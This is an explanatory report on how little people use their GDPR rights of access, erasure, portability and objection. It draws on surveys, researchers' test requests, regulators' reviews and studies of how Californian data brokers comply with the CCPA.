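# Why legally mandated digital rights often go unused, and what that means for AI obligations

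## What are these rights, and when does a right count as unused?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 to replace a 1995 directive, and it has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right to see the data that organisations hold about them, to have it deleted, to move it to another service, and to object to its use. Most people have never used any of these rights. Whether that means the law has failed depends on what the rights were for and what counts as use.

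The preamble to the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) states the purpose of these rights, which is that "natural persons should have control of their own personal data". The same passage calls for strong enforcement. The law covers nearly all organised handling of personal data. Personal data is any information relating to a living person who can be identified from it, directly or indirectly, such as a name, an order history or a phone's identification number. The law does not cover anonymous data, private household activities, national security, or police work, for which the EU has a separate directive. The GDPR applies to a company in California if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors what they do there.

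The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. It may hand the work to others, such as a hosting company, but it must still answer people's requests. Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator that hears complaints and can order a controller to comply. In nearly every country, the authority imposes fines itself. A person can also sue the controller and claim compensation.

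A controller has one month to respond to a request. It can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month. It must respond for free unless a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, in which case it can charge a fee or refuse. The controller has to prove that the request was unfounded or excessive, and it must tell anyone it refuses why and how they can complain. An authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for infringing these rights. Singh and Cobbe (2019), in *The security implications of data subject rights*, expected fines near that ceiling only for the most serious and sustained breaches.

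### The rights in an everyday case

Suppose that Marta has an account with an online clothes shop that lets its customers pay in instalments.

Under the right of access (Article 15), she can ask whether the shop holds data about her and, if it does, obtain a copy. The shop must also tell her what it uses the data for, who receives them, how long it will keep them and where it got any data she did not supply. The copy would contain her orders and returns, and perhaps a credit score she has never seen. The right is meant to let her check that the processing is lawful. It also supports her other rights, since she can hardly contest data she does not know about.

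The right to erasure (Article 17) applies when she closes her account. The shop must then delete any data that it no longer needs, held only with her consent, or held unlawfully. It may keep the invoices that tax law requires it to retain and any data it needs for a legal claim over an unpaid instalment.

Data portability (Article 20) entitles Marta to receive the data she has provided, such as her sizes and wish lists, in a machine-readable format, and to take them to a rival shop. Singh and Cobbe describe this right as more limited than access. It applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, and it does not cover a credit score that the shop calculated itself, because Marta did not provide it. The GDPR also does not require the rival to have a system that can read her file. Ursic (2018), writing in the year the law took effect, thought it was still unclear how the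 right would give people the control it was meant to give.

The strength of the right to object (Article 21) depends on why the shop uses the data. If it uses Marta's purchases to send her advertising, it must stop when she objects, with no weighing of interests. If it analyses her behaviour for another purpose that it justifies by its legitimate interests, such as spotting fraudulent returns, she must give grounds from her particular situation, and the shop may continue if it demonstrates compelling reasons.

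Finally, Marta applies to pay for a coat in instalments, and software rejects her within a second. Article 22 covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects; the preamble gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example. The shop may decide this way only if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or Marta has explicitly agreed. If the shop relies on the contract or her agreement, she can give her side, contest the result and have a person review the case. Human involvement must be more than token. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts over suspected fraud, and a court found for three of them that the company had not shown meaningful human involvement. Uber had not heard the drivers, and it could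 not show that its reviewers had the information and authority to change the outcome.

### Rights that wait for a request, duties that do not

Access, portability and objection are request-triggered rights, meaning they have no effect until an individual invokes them. If none of the shop's customers makes a request, the shop can satisfy Article 15 by doing little more than mentioning the right in its privacy notice.

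Much of the GDPR instead imposes standing duties, which protect even customers who have never heard of the law. The shop must secure its data whether or not anyone enquires. It must design its systems to process, by default, only the data each purpose requires, and assess the impact of high-risk processing before starting it. If it suffers a data breach, it must notify the authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the customers.

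Some protections exist in both forms. Marta can demand erasure, but the shop also has a general duty not to keep identifiable data longer than it needs them, so a customer who never asks should still have her old records deleted eventually. Article 22 also combines the two forms. Its restriction on purely automated decisions can be read as a limit on how the shop builds its software, but a customer gets human review only if she asks for it.

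A standing duty applies without anyone having to ask, but someone still has to check that the company complies. A shop can file an impact assessment that changes nothing about its systems (paper compliance), or keep quiet about a breach, and customers will usually be unable to notice. Rights therefore tend to fail because people do not come forward, while duties tend to fail because the company does not act and no authority checks.

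Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for failing in the standing duties of security, breach notification, default settings or impact assessment is €10 million or 2% of turnover. This is half the maximum for violating individual rights, although breaches of the law's basic principles, which include secure handling, also carry the higher maximum. If companies turn out to keep their standing duties better than they answer requests, the size of the fine is unlikely to be the reason. The record of unused GDPR rights is also a limited guide to AI, because the laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, consist mainly of standing duties rather than individual rights.

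### From knowing to a remedy

A request-triggered right helps Marta only if she knows that it exists, wants something from it and sends the request. The shop then has to answer properly. If it does not, she needs a remedy from an authority or a court.

The legislators provided for most of this chain. Controllers must list people's rights when they collect data, and they must present the right to object separately from other information, at the latest in their first communication with the person. Requests are free, and controllers must facilitate them. Someone who complains to an authority and hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court, and a non-profit organisation can bring a complaint on a person's behalf. But no article can make people want to use a right. This affects portability most, because Marta has little reason to ask for her file if no rival shop can use it.

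Losses along the chain multiply. The percentages below are invented, and start from 1,000 customers of the shop.

| Link | Share who get past it | Customers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Know of the right | 60% | 600 |
| Want to use it | 40% | 240 |
| Send a request | 40% | 96 |
| Get a proper answer | 50% | 48 |
| Get a remedy after a poor answer | 50% of the other 48 | 24 more |

That makes 72 customers out of 1,000 who end up with what the law promises, though no single link loses more than 60% of those who reach it. In general the completed share is

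*k* × *w* × *a* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

where *k*, *w* and *a* are the shares who know, want and ask, *p* is the share of requests that get a proper answer, and *r* is the share of badly answered requests that a remedy puts right. Repairing one link helps less than one might hope. A publicity campaign that told every customer about the right would raise the total from 72 to 120, if the newly informed behaved like the rest. Perfect answers to every request would raise it only to 96. Even with four in five getting past every link, about half the customers would drop out somewhere.

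The formula also leaves out the links' effects on one another. People who expect a useless reply are less likely to write, and a company that expects few complaints has less reason to reply well.

The result also depends on where one measures. Uptake, the share of entitled people who have used a right, counts everyone who sent a request, which here is 96 in 1,000, or just under 10%. It includes people who got a poor answer and doesn't show how many others would have liked to ask. If the wish were equally common among customers who had never heard of the right, 400 of the 1,000 would have a use for it. The 72 completed cases are 18% of that group, which is still poor but higher than the 7% they make up of all customers.

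### When low use is a failure

The other 600 customers do not want anything from the right, so their not using it is no evidence against it. Most people who trust a shop, or do not care whether it knows their coat size, lose nothing by not using Article 15.

A right might also work by deterrence. A shop that knows any customer can demand her file may take more care over what goes into it. The evidence for this is thin. According to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), stronger enforcement, including large fines, has led private companies to "take data protection seriously". But the phrase comes from a study based on interviews with data protection authorities, who were in effect judging their own work, and it concerns the fear of fines more than the fear of requests. It should be possible to check whether the fear of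 requests has an effect. If companies behave well because somebody might ask, the few people who do ask should mostly get good answers.

A few requests can sometimes achieve a lot. Turki describes how six Uber drivers sought their data and an explanation of how the platform's systems handled matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and the ride-hailing company Ola in a similar case, to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated decisions. Six people are too few to show up in any survey of uptake. But they had a concrete grievance and the persistence to go to court, so it would be unwise to generalise from them to Marta.

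Requests like theirs may become easier to refuse. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that it presents as simplification. Turki reports that it could let an employer resist an access request on the ground that the worker wants evidence for an employment dispute rather than data protection. Under existing law, as Singh and Cobbe read it, people need not state their motives. The change is not yet law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but White noted in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own.

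Usage figures alone therefore cannot show how well a right is working. A more useful approach is to distinguish three outcomes and apply them to one right or duty at a time, in a given place and period, because the right to object to advertising may work well in a country where the right to portability does not.

A rule is *honoured* when companies routinely meet it. For a right, the best evidence is that a broad sample of controllers answer test requests completely and on time. For a standing duty, it is an inspection or outside measurement showing that companies have done what the duty requires, not just the paperwork. A right that few people use can still be honoured in this sense.

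A rule is *selectively enforced* when companies comply with it, or authorities punish breaches of it, only for some parties or in some places. Showing this requires similar breaches with different consequences, such as an order against one company but no action against another, or a fine in one country for conduct that draws no response in a neighbouring one. Raw totals of fines are weak evidence, because countries differ in how many large companies they host.

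A rule is *dormant* when it remains law but is neither used nor enforced. Showing this requires evidence that people with a reason to invoke the right hardly ever do (or, for a duty, that companies do not carry it out), and that the authorities do not act on breaches. A lack of fines is not enough, because everyone may be obeying the rule.

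## How many people have used their GDPR rights?

In March 2019, the share of people in the EU who said they had used a GDPR right ranged from 8% to 24%, depending on the right. No later EU-wide survey appears to have included the same questions, so these figures are still the best available, although they are more than seven years old. They probably overstate the use of data portability and may understate how many people have objected to marketing.

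The figures come from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. Ten months after the GDPR began to apply, the polling company Kantar interviewed 27,524 people aged 15 and over. The European Commission's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019) summarises their answers, which also cover the right to have wrong data corrected (Article 16).

| Right | Had heard of it | Had used it | Users as a share of those who had heard of it |
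|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 65% | 18% | 28% |
| Correction | 61% | 16% | 26% |
| Objection to direct marketing | 59% | 24% | 41% |
| Erasure | 57% | 13% | 23% |
| Data portability | 50% | 13% | 26% |
| A say in automated decisions | 41% | 8% | 20% |

Ignorance explains only part of the low use. About two in three people had heard of the right of access, but fewer than three in ten of those had used it. In the formula given earlier, the survey measures *k*, the share who know of a right, and *k* × *w* × *a*, the share who have sent a request. Dividing the second by the first gives *w* × *a*, which is about 0.28 for access. *w* and *a* can't be separated, because the survey does not distinguish people who never wanted their data from people who wanted it but never asked.

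The figures in the "used" column can't be added together to get the share of people who have used any right, because one person may have used several. At least 24% had used one or more, and the real share is presumably higher.

The rows also cover different lengths of time. People could already make access requests under the 1995 directive, so someone answering in 2019 might have been reporting a request from years earlier. Portability was new in May 2018, so respondents had had at most ten months to use it. It is therefore odd that as many people reported using portability as erasure, since more people had heard of erasure and it is useful to anyone who closes an account.

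### Why other surveys give different answers

With 27,524 interviews, chance alone would move an EU-wide percentage by less than one point. The results of other surveys differ from this one's by much more.

The right to data portability is the clearest example of the problem. In 2020 the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) surveyed a representative sample of 995 people in Germany. Only about a quarter knew of this right, half the share that Eurobarometer had found across the EU. It was the least known GDPR right among respondents and the one they found hardest to understand. Two-thirds had already switched from one online service to another, so they had had occasions to use it.

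Kantar's wording may explain much of the gap. It asked about "the right to move your data from one provider to another". Someone who had kept a phone number when changing mobile networks could reasonably have said yes, although phone companies offered that service under separate rules long before the GDPR. This reading of the question would explain both the high awareness and the high use, but it remains a guess because nobody seems to have tested how many respondents understood the question this way.

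*The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality* (Potter, Corren and colleagues, 2023), a review of the research, gives a lower estimate of portability use. It cites a survey in which only 7% of respondents had used the right. The review covers 201 sources, of which 170 are academic papers and the rest include news articles, opinion surveys and regulators' websites. It groups their findings by theme but does not pool the numbers, so the 7% figure comes from a single survey, and the size of the review does not make it more reliable.

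Before the GDPR applied, about 40% of the people in one study said they would "definitely" use the right to erasure. Surveys one and two years later found that only about 15% had used it. Even if all of those users had earlier said "definitely", more than 60% of the people who gave that answer had not followed through. Surveys of intention are therefore a poor guide to how many people will use a proposed right.

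The 15% is close to Eurobarometer's 13%. But in another study in the same review, 70% of respondents had never applied for data deletion, so up to 30% had. The difference may come from what people count as using a right. Someone who asks a shop to close an old account has requested deletion in the ordinary sense, but may not think of it as exercising a legal right.

The same uncertainty affects objections to marketing, where it would make the Eurobarometer figure too low. Potter and colleagues cite research in which about 66% of US consumers had opted out of emails from online retailers. American law differs, but Europeans get unsubscribe links too, and many who click them may not connect doing so with the GDPR.

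Survey results also depend on who is sampled. In November 2019, before its representative survey, bidt questioned 246 people, most of them young and highly educated. According to bidt's *Data Portability*, 89% of them knew of the right to erasure, compared with 57% in Eurobarometer. Even in this group, fewer than a third had heard of the right to data portability.

A newer study, *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), examined access requests to Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Of the 400 online panel members who took part, 72% said they had already known of the right of access and 29% had used it. The researchers found these numbers surprisingly high and suggested this was because academics often recruit people from such panels to donate their social media data, which they must first request. The researchers had also explained Article 15 to the participants before asking whether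 they knew of it, which may have made it easier to say yes.

People may also report things they did not do. The *Public Attitudes Survey* (2025), published by Ireland's data protection authority, the Data Protection Commission, allows a rough check. Of 1,034 adults, 13% said they had raised an issue about how an organisation processed their data. Just over half of those said they had dealt with the authority, and just over half of that smaller group said they had done so about a complaint. This implies that between 3% and 4% of Ireland's roughly four million adults, or well over 100,000 people, had dealt with the authority about a complaint. Yet the European Commission puts complaints to all EU data protection authorities at a little over 100,000 a year, and Ireland has about 1% of the EU's population. The Irish answers may go back several years, and the estimate rests on only about 40 respondents,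 but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some people overstated what they had done.

### What companies have counted

Company records do not depend on anyone's memory, but few are public, and the public ones vary widely. Potter and colleagues found companies that had received no access requests and fewer than ten requests to delete a profile in a year, which they had not expected. Google has recorded millions of data exports.

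Google's Takeout tool lets people download the data they have stored in more than 70 Google products, including Gmail and Photos. Google's *Our work to move data portability forward* (2020) gave an average of more than two million exports a month. In *Building data portability to help consumers choose*, Erickson and Lange (2022) put the monthly average at 8.2 million. Both worked on public policy at Google, and their article argued for the company's approach to portability, but that is no reason to doubt the count.

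The difficulty is that a count of exports is not a share of people. To turn one into the other, one needs to know how many people made the exports and how many could have. If *E* is the number of exports a month, *n* the average number of exports a year by each person who makes any, and *U* the number of users, then the share of users who export something in a year is

12*E* / (*n* × *U*)

At 8.2 million exports a month, *E* is about 98 million a year. Google published neither *n* nor *U* with the count. If there were one billion users and nobody exported more than once a year, uptake would be 9.8%. If there were three billion users and each person who exported did so six times a year, uptake would be about 0.5%. Both pairs of values are invented to show that the same total is compatible with very different rates of uptake.

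Some people may have exported their data repeatedly, because by 2020 Google let them schedule exports. Between the two announcements, the monthly number of exports roughly quadrupled, while the number of files exported per year only doubled, from about 200 billion in 2019 to 400 billion in 2021. The average export therefore contained fewer files. This could be because the same people were exporting more often, or because people with smaller accounts had started exporting.

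An export does not show that the person has changed service, either. Google says people also use Takeout to make backups or to see what is in their account. In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*, 11% of participants said they had requested their data to keep a backup. Counting switches would require seeing the data arrive at a rival service and the person start using it. Someone who moves photos to another service but keeps their Google account has used portability without leaving. Many of the exports have nothing to do with the GDPR, since Google offers the tool worldwide and had let people export their data for years before the law applied.

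Despite these limits, the Takeout count casts further doubt on Eurobarometer's portability figure. In March 2019 the EU, including the United Kingdom, had more than 400 million people aged 15 and over. If 13% of them had used the right, that would be over 50 million people in ten months. At the rate Google gave in 2020, Takeout would have handled about 20 million exports worldwide in that time, including backups and repeats. Other companies also had export tools, and some people would have made requests by email, but 50 million Europeans using the right would probably have left more evidence.

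### How the European Commission has read the evidence

In its first mandatory review of the GDPR, in June 2020, the European Commission concluded that people were not making full use of their right to data portability, and it promised to look for practical ways to increase its use. *Two years of GDPR* (2020), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, found "little sign of people exercising this right".

Lawyers came to a similar view in January 2022, when a group writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asked colleagues in all 27 EU countries about court cases and regulatory action on portability. Most reported none. The most relevant cases they found were brought by the Uber and Ola drivers, whose portability requests the Amsterdam court of first instance had rejected because the drivers had not explained what further data they were entitled to. A lack of lawsuits is weak evidence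 of a lack of use, since people do not sue over a right that companies respect. But the same lawyers described a large body of case law on access, and it would be surprising if companies honoured portability so much better that nobody had reason to complain.

In its second review, in 2024, the Commission was more positive, stating that individuals "actively exercise their rights under the GDPR". Its source was a position that the member states' governments had adopted in December 2023, not a survey or a count of requests. In the 2024 Eurobarometer results included in the review, which cover only awareness, 72% of people had heard of the GDPR, up from 67% in 2019, and 40% knew what it was, up from 36%. Awareness rose much more in some countries, notably France, where the share who had heard of the law went from 44% to 64%. Greater awareness may well have led to more requests, but these figures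 cannot show that it did.

In the review, controllers, the organisations that receive requests, told the Commission that people used the right of access most often. Businesses added that requests for erasure were growing, while people rarely used the rights to correction and objection. This seems to contradict the 2019 survey, in which objection to marketing was the most used right and correction was used more than erasure.

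Both may be right. When a customer clicks "unsubscribe" or corrects an address in an account menu, software handles it, and the staff who deal with formal requests may never hear of it. An access request is more likely to reach them. Controllers therefore know more about the requests that cause them work than about the rest. Their reports are useful for ranking formal requests, but not for estimating what share of the public has made one. Some controllers also complained about the high number of requests they had to answer, but other companies could still receive none if people mostly write to a few large organisations.

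The Commission no longer relies on Article 20 alone for portability. It also points to newer laws, including the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to provide continuous access to users' data.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys report much higher numbers, mainly because they measure something broader. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rights in its own law after leaving the EU. The *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025* (2025), from the ICO, the British data protection authority, found that 76% of 8,019 adults surveyed online had exercised at least one information right and 21% had exercised none. But the survey's list of rights included viewing an organisation's privacy policy, asking it to stop electronic marketing, and making a freedom of information request, which is not a GDPR right. Only 45% knew they had a legal right to find out whether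 a company held their data and to get copies.

In the British survey, the share of people who had exercised each listed right rose between 2024 and 2025, except for stopping electronic marketing, which was already common. The ICO also telephoned 500 people who hardly use digital technology, a group that makes up about 7% of the population. Only 56% of them recognised any of the listed rights as a legal entitlement, compared with 76% of the online sample. Online-only surveys miss these people, so they tend to overstate the population's awareness.

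Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes a similar headline figure. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus lags EU average in online data protection habits* (2026) reports that 76.9% of the EU's internet users took steps in 2025 to manage access to their personal data. DBnomics' *Privacy and protection of personal data (2020 onwards)* lists the six actions that count towards this figure. Five are reading a privacy policy, restricting access to one's location, limiting who can see a profile, refusing the use of data for advertising, and checking that a website is secure. Each takes only a click or a glance, and none requires a company to answer a request.

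Only the sixth action resembles exercising a data subject right. Eurostat asks whether, in the previous three months, people asked a website or search engine for access to the data it held about them in order to update or delete that data. The question combines access, correction and erasure, and it leaves out employers, banks and public bodies. Spain's national statistics institute, INE, put the share at 18.7%. *Internet Security and Integrity*, from Ireland's CSO, gives a 2025 figure of 16% for men aged 16 to 29.

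Taken at face value, the Spanish figure would mean that a larger share of people had asked for an update or deletion within three months than the share of Europeans who, by 2019, had ever used the right to erasure (13%). Spain may differ from the rest of the EU, and use may have grown. But respondents may also be counting times they edited a profile or cleared a search history, which again makes it hard to distinguish formal requests from the use of ordinary settings.

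The two surveys also have different denominators. Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026) defines internet users as people aged 16 to 74 who have been online in the past three months, and 94% of that age group met this definition in 2025. Eurobarometer's percentages for 2019 cover everyone aged 15 and over, including the 16% who did not use the internet. If none of those people had made an access request, the 18% of respondents who had would be about 21% of internet users. This adjustment is too small to explain why the headline figures are now so much higher.

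The volume of requests has become a political question. Supporters of the Digital Omnibus argue that people misuse the right of access, which the campaign group noyb disputed in April 2026. CADE's *NOYB analysis finds most data access requests under GDPR not properly handled* reports that noyb cited a survey in which most data protection officers, the staff who oversee compliance inside organisations, did not regard access requests as a significant burden. That could be because companies receive few requests or because they handle a larger number efficiently. The GDPR does not oblige controllers to publish how many requests they receive, so there is no EU-wide total against which to check either side's claims.

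## What do companies send back when someone asks?

Most online services reply when someone invokes a GDPR right, but most replies fall short of what the law requires. The best evidence comes from researchers who sent real requests and checked the replies. In the most detailed test, about three-quarters of services sent a data export on time, but fewer than three in ten sent one that was complete and in a usable format.

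### Requests for a portable copy

Portability is the easiest right to test because the GDPR requires companies to send the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format". A researcher can open the file and check whether it meets that standard. A CSV file, a plain table with commas between the values, qualifies. A PDF is doubtful because software struggles to extract individual values from it.

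Wong and Henderson (2019), in *The Right to Data Portability in Practice*, sent 230 requests to a wide range of controllers in 2018, soon after the GDPR began to apply. Of these requests, 172 (74.8%) produced a result, including some where the controller said it held no data. Not all the files met the GDPR's format rule, and some controllers confused portability with other rights.

Two years later, Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test with a stricter standard in *Data Portability between Online Services*. Three of them sent requests to 182 services, a mix of Germany's most visited websites and services where they already had accounts. If none of the three had an account with a service, one of them created an account and used it for a few days to generate data to request.

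Of the 182 services, 135 sent an export within the legal time limit. Another 23 never replied, and 24 replied but did not send an export, in some cases after confirming the request. Only 69 of the exports were in a suitable format, and 52 of those contained everything the researchers knew they had supplied. So 28.6% of requests got a proper answer. The 50% assumed in the invented example of Marta's shop now looks too high.

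Even the 28.6% figure comes from a lenient test of completeness. Official guidelines say an export should also include data a service records while people use it, such as location history. Syrmoudis and colleagues did not require this because they could not know what each service had recorded.

Some services seem to have misunderstood the request rather than resisted it. Twenty of the 135 treated it as an access request, although the researchers had named the right they were using. An access request does not require a machine-readable file, so this mistake probably explains some of the wrong formats. More than 90% of financial and legal services failed the full test, mainly because of the format.

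How the request was sent also made some difference. The researchers used a download button or web form where they found one, and emailed the other 114 services. Based on their figures, at least 29% of the email requests failed to produce an export in time, compared with at most 21% of the other requests.

Since 2018, services' median wait had fallen from 19 days to 4. But the share that delivered anything in time was 74.2%, almost the same as the 74.8% Wong and Henderson found. The two samples differ, so this is weak evidence about a trend, but it gives no sign that the unresponsive companies were improving.

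*SoK* (Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues, 2023), a review of 270 computer science papers on privacy laws, reports these two tests alongside a third. Across the three, 25% to 30% of companies missed the 30-day deadline for portability exports, and 40% to 50% of the files were in unsuitable formats. These figures are the ranges of the three results, not weighted averages, but it is reassuring that the results are so close.

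### Why large services gave more data than small ones

Syrmoudis and colleagues used websites' traffic rank to measure their popularity and found that popular services made it easier for users to move their data than less popular ones did. Economists had predicted the opposite. They expected a dominant service to release no more than the law demands, because it profits from being the only company that holds its users' data. They expected a small rival to make both export and import easy, because it has little to lose and could win customers by letting them bring their data along.

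The researchers graded each export from 1 to 4. An export with no personal data scored 1, and one with only the data a person had supplied scored 2. Data observed from the person's use of the service raised the score to 3, and the company's inferences about the person raised it to 4. Services among the world's 400 most visited averaged 2.93, compared with 2.57 for those ranked 6,500th or lower.

The link held after the researchers allowed for differences between industries. In their regression, the coefficient on the logarithm of a service's rank was −0.161. If the logarithm is the natural one, a service ranked 10,000th has

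*e*^(−0.161 × ln 10) ≈ 0.69

times the odds of reaching a higher grade that a service ranked 1,000th has, or about 30% lower odds. This is a moderate difference. Popular services were also not significantly more likely to pass the full legal test, so they gave more kinds of data without being reliably more compliant.

Syrmoudis and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the large services lost nothing by releasing more data, because hardly any rival could use the files. They expect large services to release less if direct transfers between services become easy. The other is that small services may record and infer less about their users, and so have less to export. The grades cannot rule this out, since a company that withholds location data scores the same as one that never collected any. The result is therefore weak evidence of how willing large companies are to help their users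 leave.

### Data with nowhere to go

To switch services, a person also needs the new service to accept the file. Syrmoudis and colleagues searched the menus and help pages of 190 services for ways to import data. None offered a way to import a file that another service had produced in response to a portability request, such as a Facebook export.

Of the 190 services, 146 (76.8%) had no import function. Of the other 44, only 13 could import data for all their main functions. Eleven could import data only for minor functions, such as a survey site that accepts contact lists but not surveys. None of the map services in the sample let users import anything, although someone switching to a new map service would want to keep their saved places.

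Here too, popular services did slightly better than small ones. On a scale where 1 meant no import and 4 meant full import, the 400 most visited services averaged 1.58 and those ranked 6,500th or lower averaged 1.33. Small companies do not seem to have been using portability to win customers from large ones.

Imports are voluntary under the GDPR, and companies have practical reasons not to offer them. Building an import function costs money, and the exporting company can break it at any time by changing the structure of its files. Ten services would also need 90 converters to read each other's files directly, one for each direction between each pair. With a common hub, each would need only one connection. In 2020 the leading attempt at such a hub, the Data Transfer Project, was still at the test stage and had few members.

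Two industries show that imports are possible. Banks had the highest share of full import functions, very likely because a separate EU law requires them to help customers move their payment accounts. Fitness tracker companies mostly accepted data from elsewhere, apparently because they wanted it, since the researchers knew of no law requiring them to. Of all the services, 45% let people sign in through another company, usually Facebook or Google, and imported some data from it. That kind of import is easy to set up, but the other company decides what to share.

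These counts date from 2020, and imports may have become more common since. Still, the counts help explain the low uptake of portability in the surveys.

### Answers to access requests

Responses to access requests are harder to assess because people who ask for their data usually do not know what the company holds, so they cannot tell whether the answer is complete.

Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten (2018), in *Collectively exercising the right of access*, dealt with this by comparing answers. They and five volunteers sent 106 requests, most of them to Dutch organisations and more than half to public bodies. They used a similar right under the Dutch law that preceded the GDPR. About half the requests got an answer within the four weeks the law allowed, and about 80% eventually got one, after 47 first reminders and 21 second ones. Only 22% of the organisations answered every part of the request,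 including where the data came from and who had received it.

Amsterdam's Schiphol airport sent four people the same polite but misleading letter, which said that the airport held no data about them. One had asked about a particular recent flight, and another about the tracking of phones over Wi-Fi. When the researchers wrote again, the airport replied that it did keep luggage and boarding-pass data, but deleted it after a few days.

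The Dutch employee insurance agency, UWV, told a volunteer that it used none of her data. It sent her many pages of records after she pointed out that, according to its own website, it processed the work and income history of every employee in the country. Someone less persistent would have believed the first letter, so reply rates can be high even when many of the answers are wrong.

Tests under the GDPR have not been much more encouraging. Birrell and colleagues list studies in which about 24% to 46% of websites missed the deadline for access requests. The content also disappointed people. In one study, 82% of users wanted to see the data companies had derived about them, but only 39% of the answers included any.

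The lowest figure comes from noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), which covers 121 access requests connected with noyb's own cases since 2018, with at most two per company. Of these requests, 16.5% received a satisfactory answer, 53.7% an incomplete one, and almost 30% none. noyb published the figures to oppose the limits on access requests in the Commission's Digital Omnibus.

The 16.5% is not an estimate of how companies treat people in general. noyb takes on cases where it believes a company has broken the law, and a customer who gets a full answer has less reason to go to noyb. Suppose that companies answer a share *p* of all requests properly, and that a badly answered request is *b* times as likely as a well-answered one to end up in noyb's files. Proper answers then make up this share of the files:

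*p* / (*p* + *b* × (1 − *p*))

If companies answered half of all requests properly and *b* were 5, the share would be 16.7%, almost exactly what noyb found. Nobody knows the real value of *b*, but it would be lower if many of the cases began with another grievance and the access request was only a first step.

noyb argues that ordinary people would do worse than its clients, who have legal support and can send repeated reminders. The Dutch experience with follow-up letters makes this plausible. The bias could therefore run in both directions, though the selection of cases seems likely to be the stronger effect.

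The figures are more useful as evidence of what happens when people follow up. noyb reports that TikTok, AliExpress and WeChat still had not fully answered after several follow-up requests. It also found that most of the big technology companies in its sample, which usually have automated tools for access requests, gave incomplete answers or none. This can be consistent with the finding that popular services give fuller exports, because a download can include years of posts without naming the companies that received the data, and an access request covers both.

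That the few people who ask so often get poor answers counts against the idea that the right of access works by deterrence.

### What the authorities found

Data protection authorities have judged compliance more favourably. In 2024, 30 of them reviewed how controllers handle access requests, as part of a joint review that their shared body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), coordinates on one topic each year. According to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right of access by controllers* (2025), about two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average to high. Seven chose "average", eleven "high" and one "very high". Ten said that the answers were too varied or too few to rate.

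Much of the difference from the experiments comes from method. The authorities sent a questionnaire, so controllers were mostly describing their own procedures, and only some authorities also checked internal documents. The authorities contacted 13,893 controllers and heard from 1,185, or 8.5%. Three countries that wrote to thousands of controllers and got few replies pulled this rate down, while every controller under formal investigation responded. The EDPB mentions fear of an investigation as a possible reason for not replying. Controllers with poor procedures therefore had a good reason not to respond, whereas they are probably over-represented in noyb's files.

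The faults the authorities did find resemble those in the experiments. Some controllers searched only their most commonly used databases, or sent a ready-made selection of data. Others gave general information instead of details about the person who asked.

About 74% of the controllers reported ten requests or fewer in 2023. These included a few large controllers and some that the authorities had received questions or complaints about. The EDPB suspects that staff often fail to recognise an access request, and many controllers keep no central record, so the true numbers are probably higher.

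Controllers that received more requests tended to comply better, because they were more likely to have a set procedure. Large organisations also did better, and they tend to receive more requests, so it is hard to separate the effect of practice from that of resources. But if practice matters, low uptake lowers the quality of answers, because companies that receive few requests have little chance to improve.

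The EDPB's next review covered deletion. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which the Board adopted in February, draws on answers from 764 controllers. Of the 32 authorities involved, nine ran formal investigations and 23 only gathered facts, according to CADE's *EDPB report highlights gaps in implementation of the right to erasure*. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Delete and Disclose* highlights the finding that many controllers follow good practices.

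*Data protection digest 3-17 Feb 2026* (2026), from the consultancy TechGDPR, reports that many authorities were concerned about controllers with missing or incomplete procedures for erasure requests. Some controllers also had trouble deciding when the right applies, since they must weigh it against other rights and freedoms. Others anonymised data instead of deleting it, with mixed success. As with access requests, a questionnaire can show that a company has a deletion procedure, but not that it has deleted the data.

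### Data brokers under Californian law

Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. California requires them to register, which makes it possible to test how the whole industry responds to requests. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents demand a copy of their data, have it deleted or stop its sale. A broker has 45 days to answer a request for access or deletion.

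van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, set out to contact all 543 registered brokers. After they removed duplicates and brokers they could not reach, one researcher sent 454 access requests under her or his own name. No answer ever came from 43% of the brokers. Another 51.5% answered on time, and the rest answered late. Most said they had no data about the researcher, and only 22 sent any. With a single requester, nobody could check how many of the "no data" answers were true.

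By comparison, 13% of the online services in Syrmoudis and colleagues' test never replied. One likely reason for the gap is that a broker can ignore a stranger without risking the loss of a customer.

*Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026), by a related team, tested deletion and opt-out requests in late 2025. The researchers used two invented people so that brokers could not look up the researchers and guess that this was a test. Of 322 deletion requests, 70% produced no notice of the outcome, although the law requires one. Some brokers may have considered the confirmation screen after a web form to be their answer, so they were not necessarily all ignoring the law on purpose.

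Because the team used invented people, it could not test whether brokers really deleted anything. Several brokers carelessly replied that they had deleted data about a person who had never existed. Three others started sending marketing emails to the invented people.

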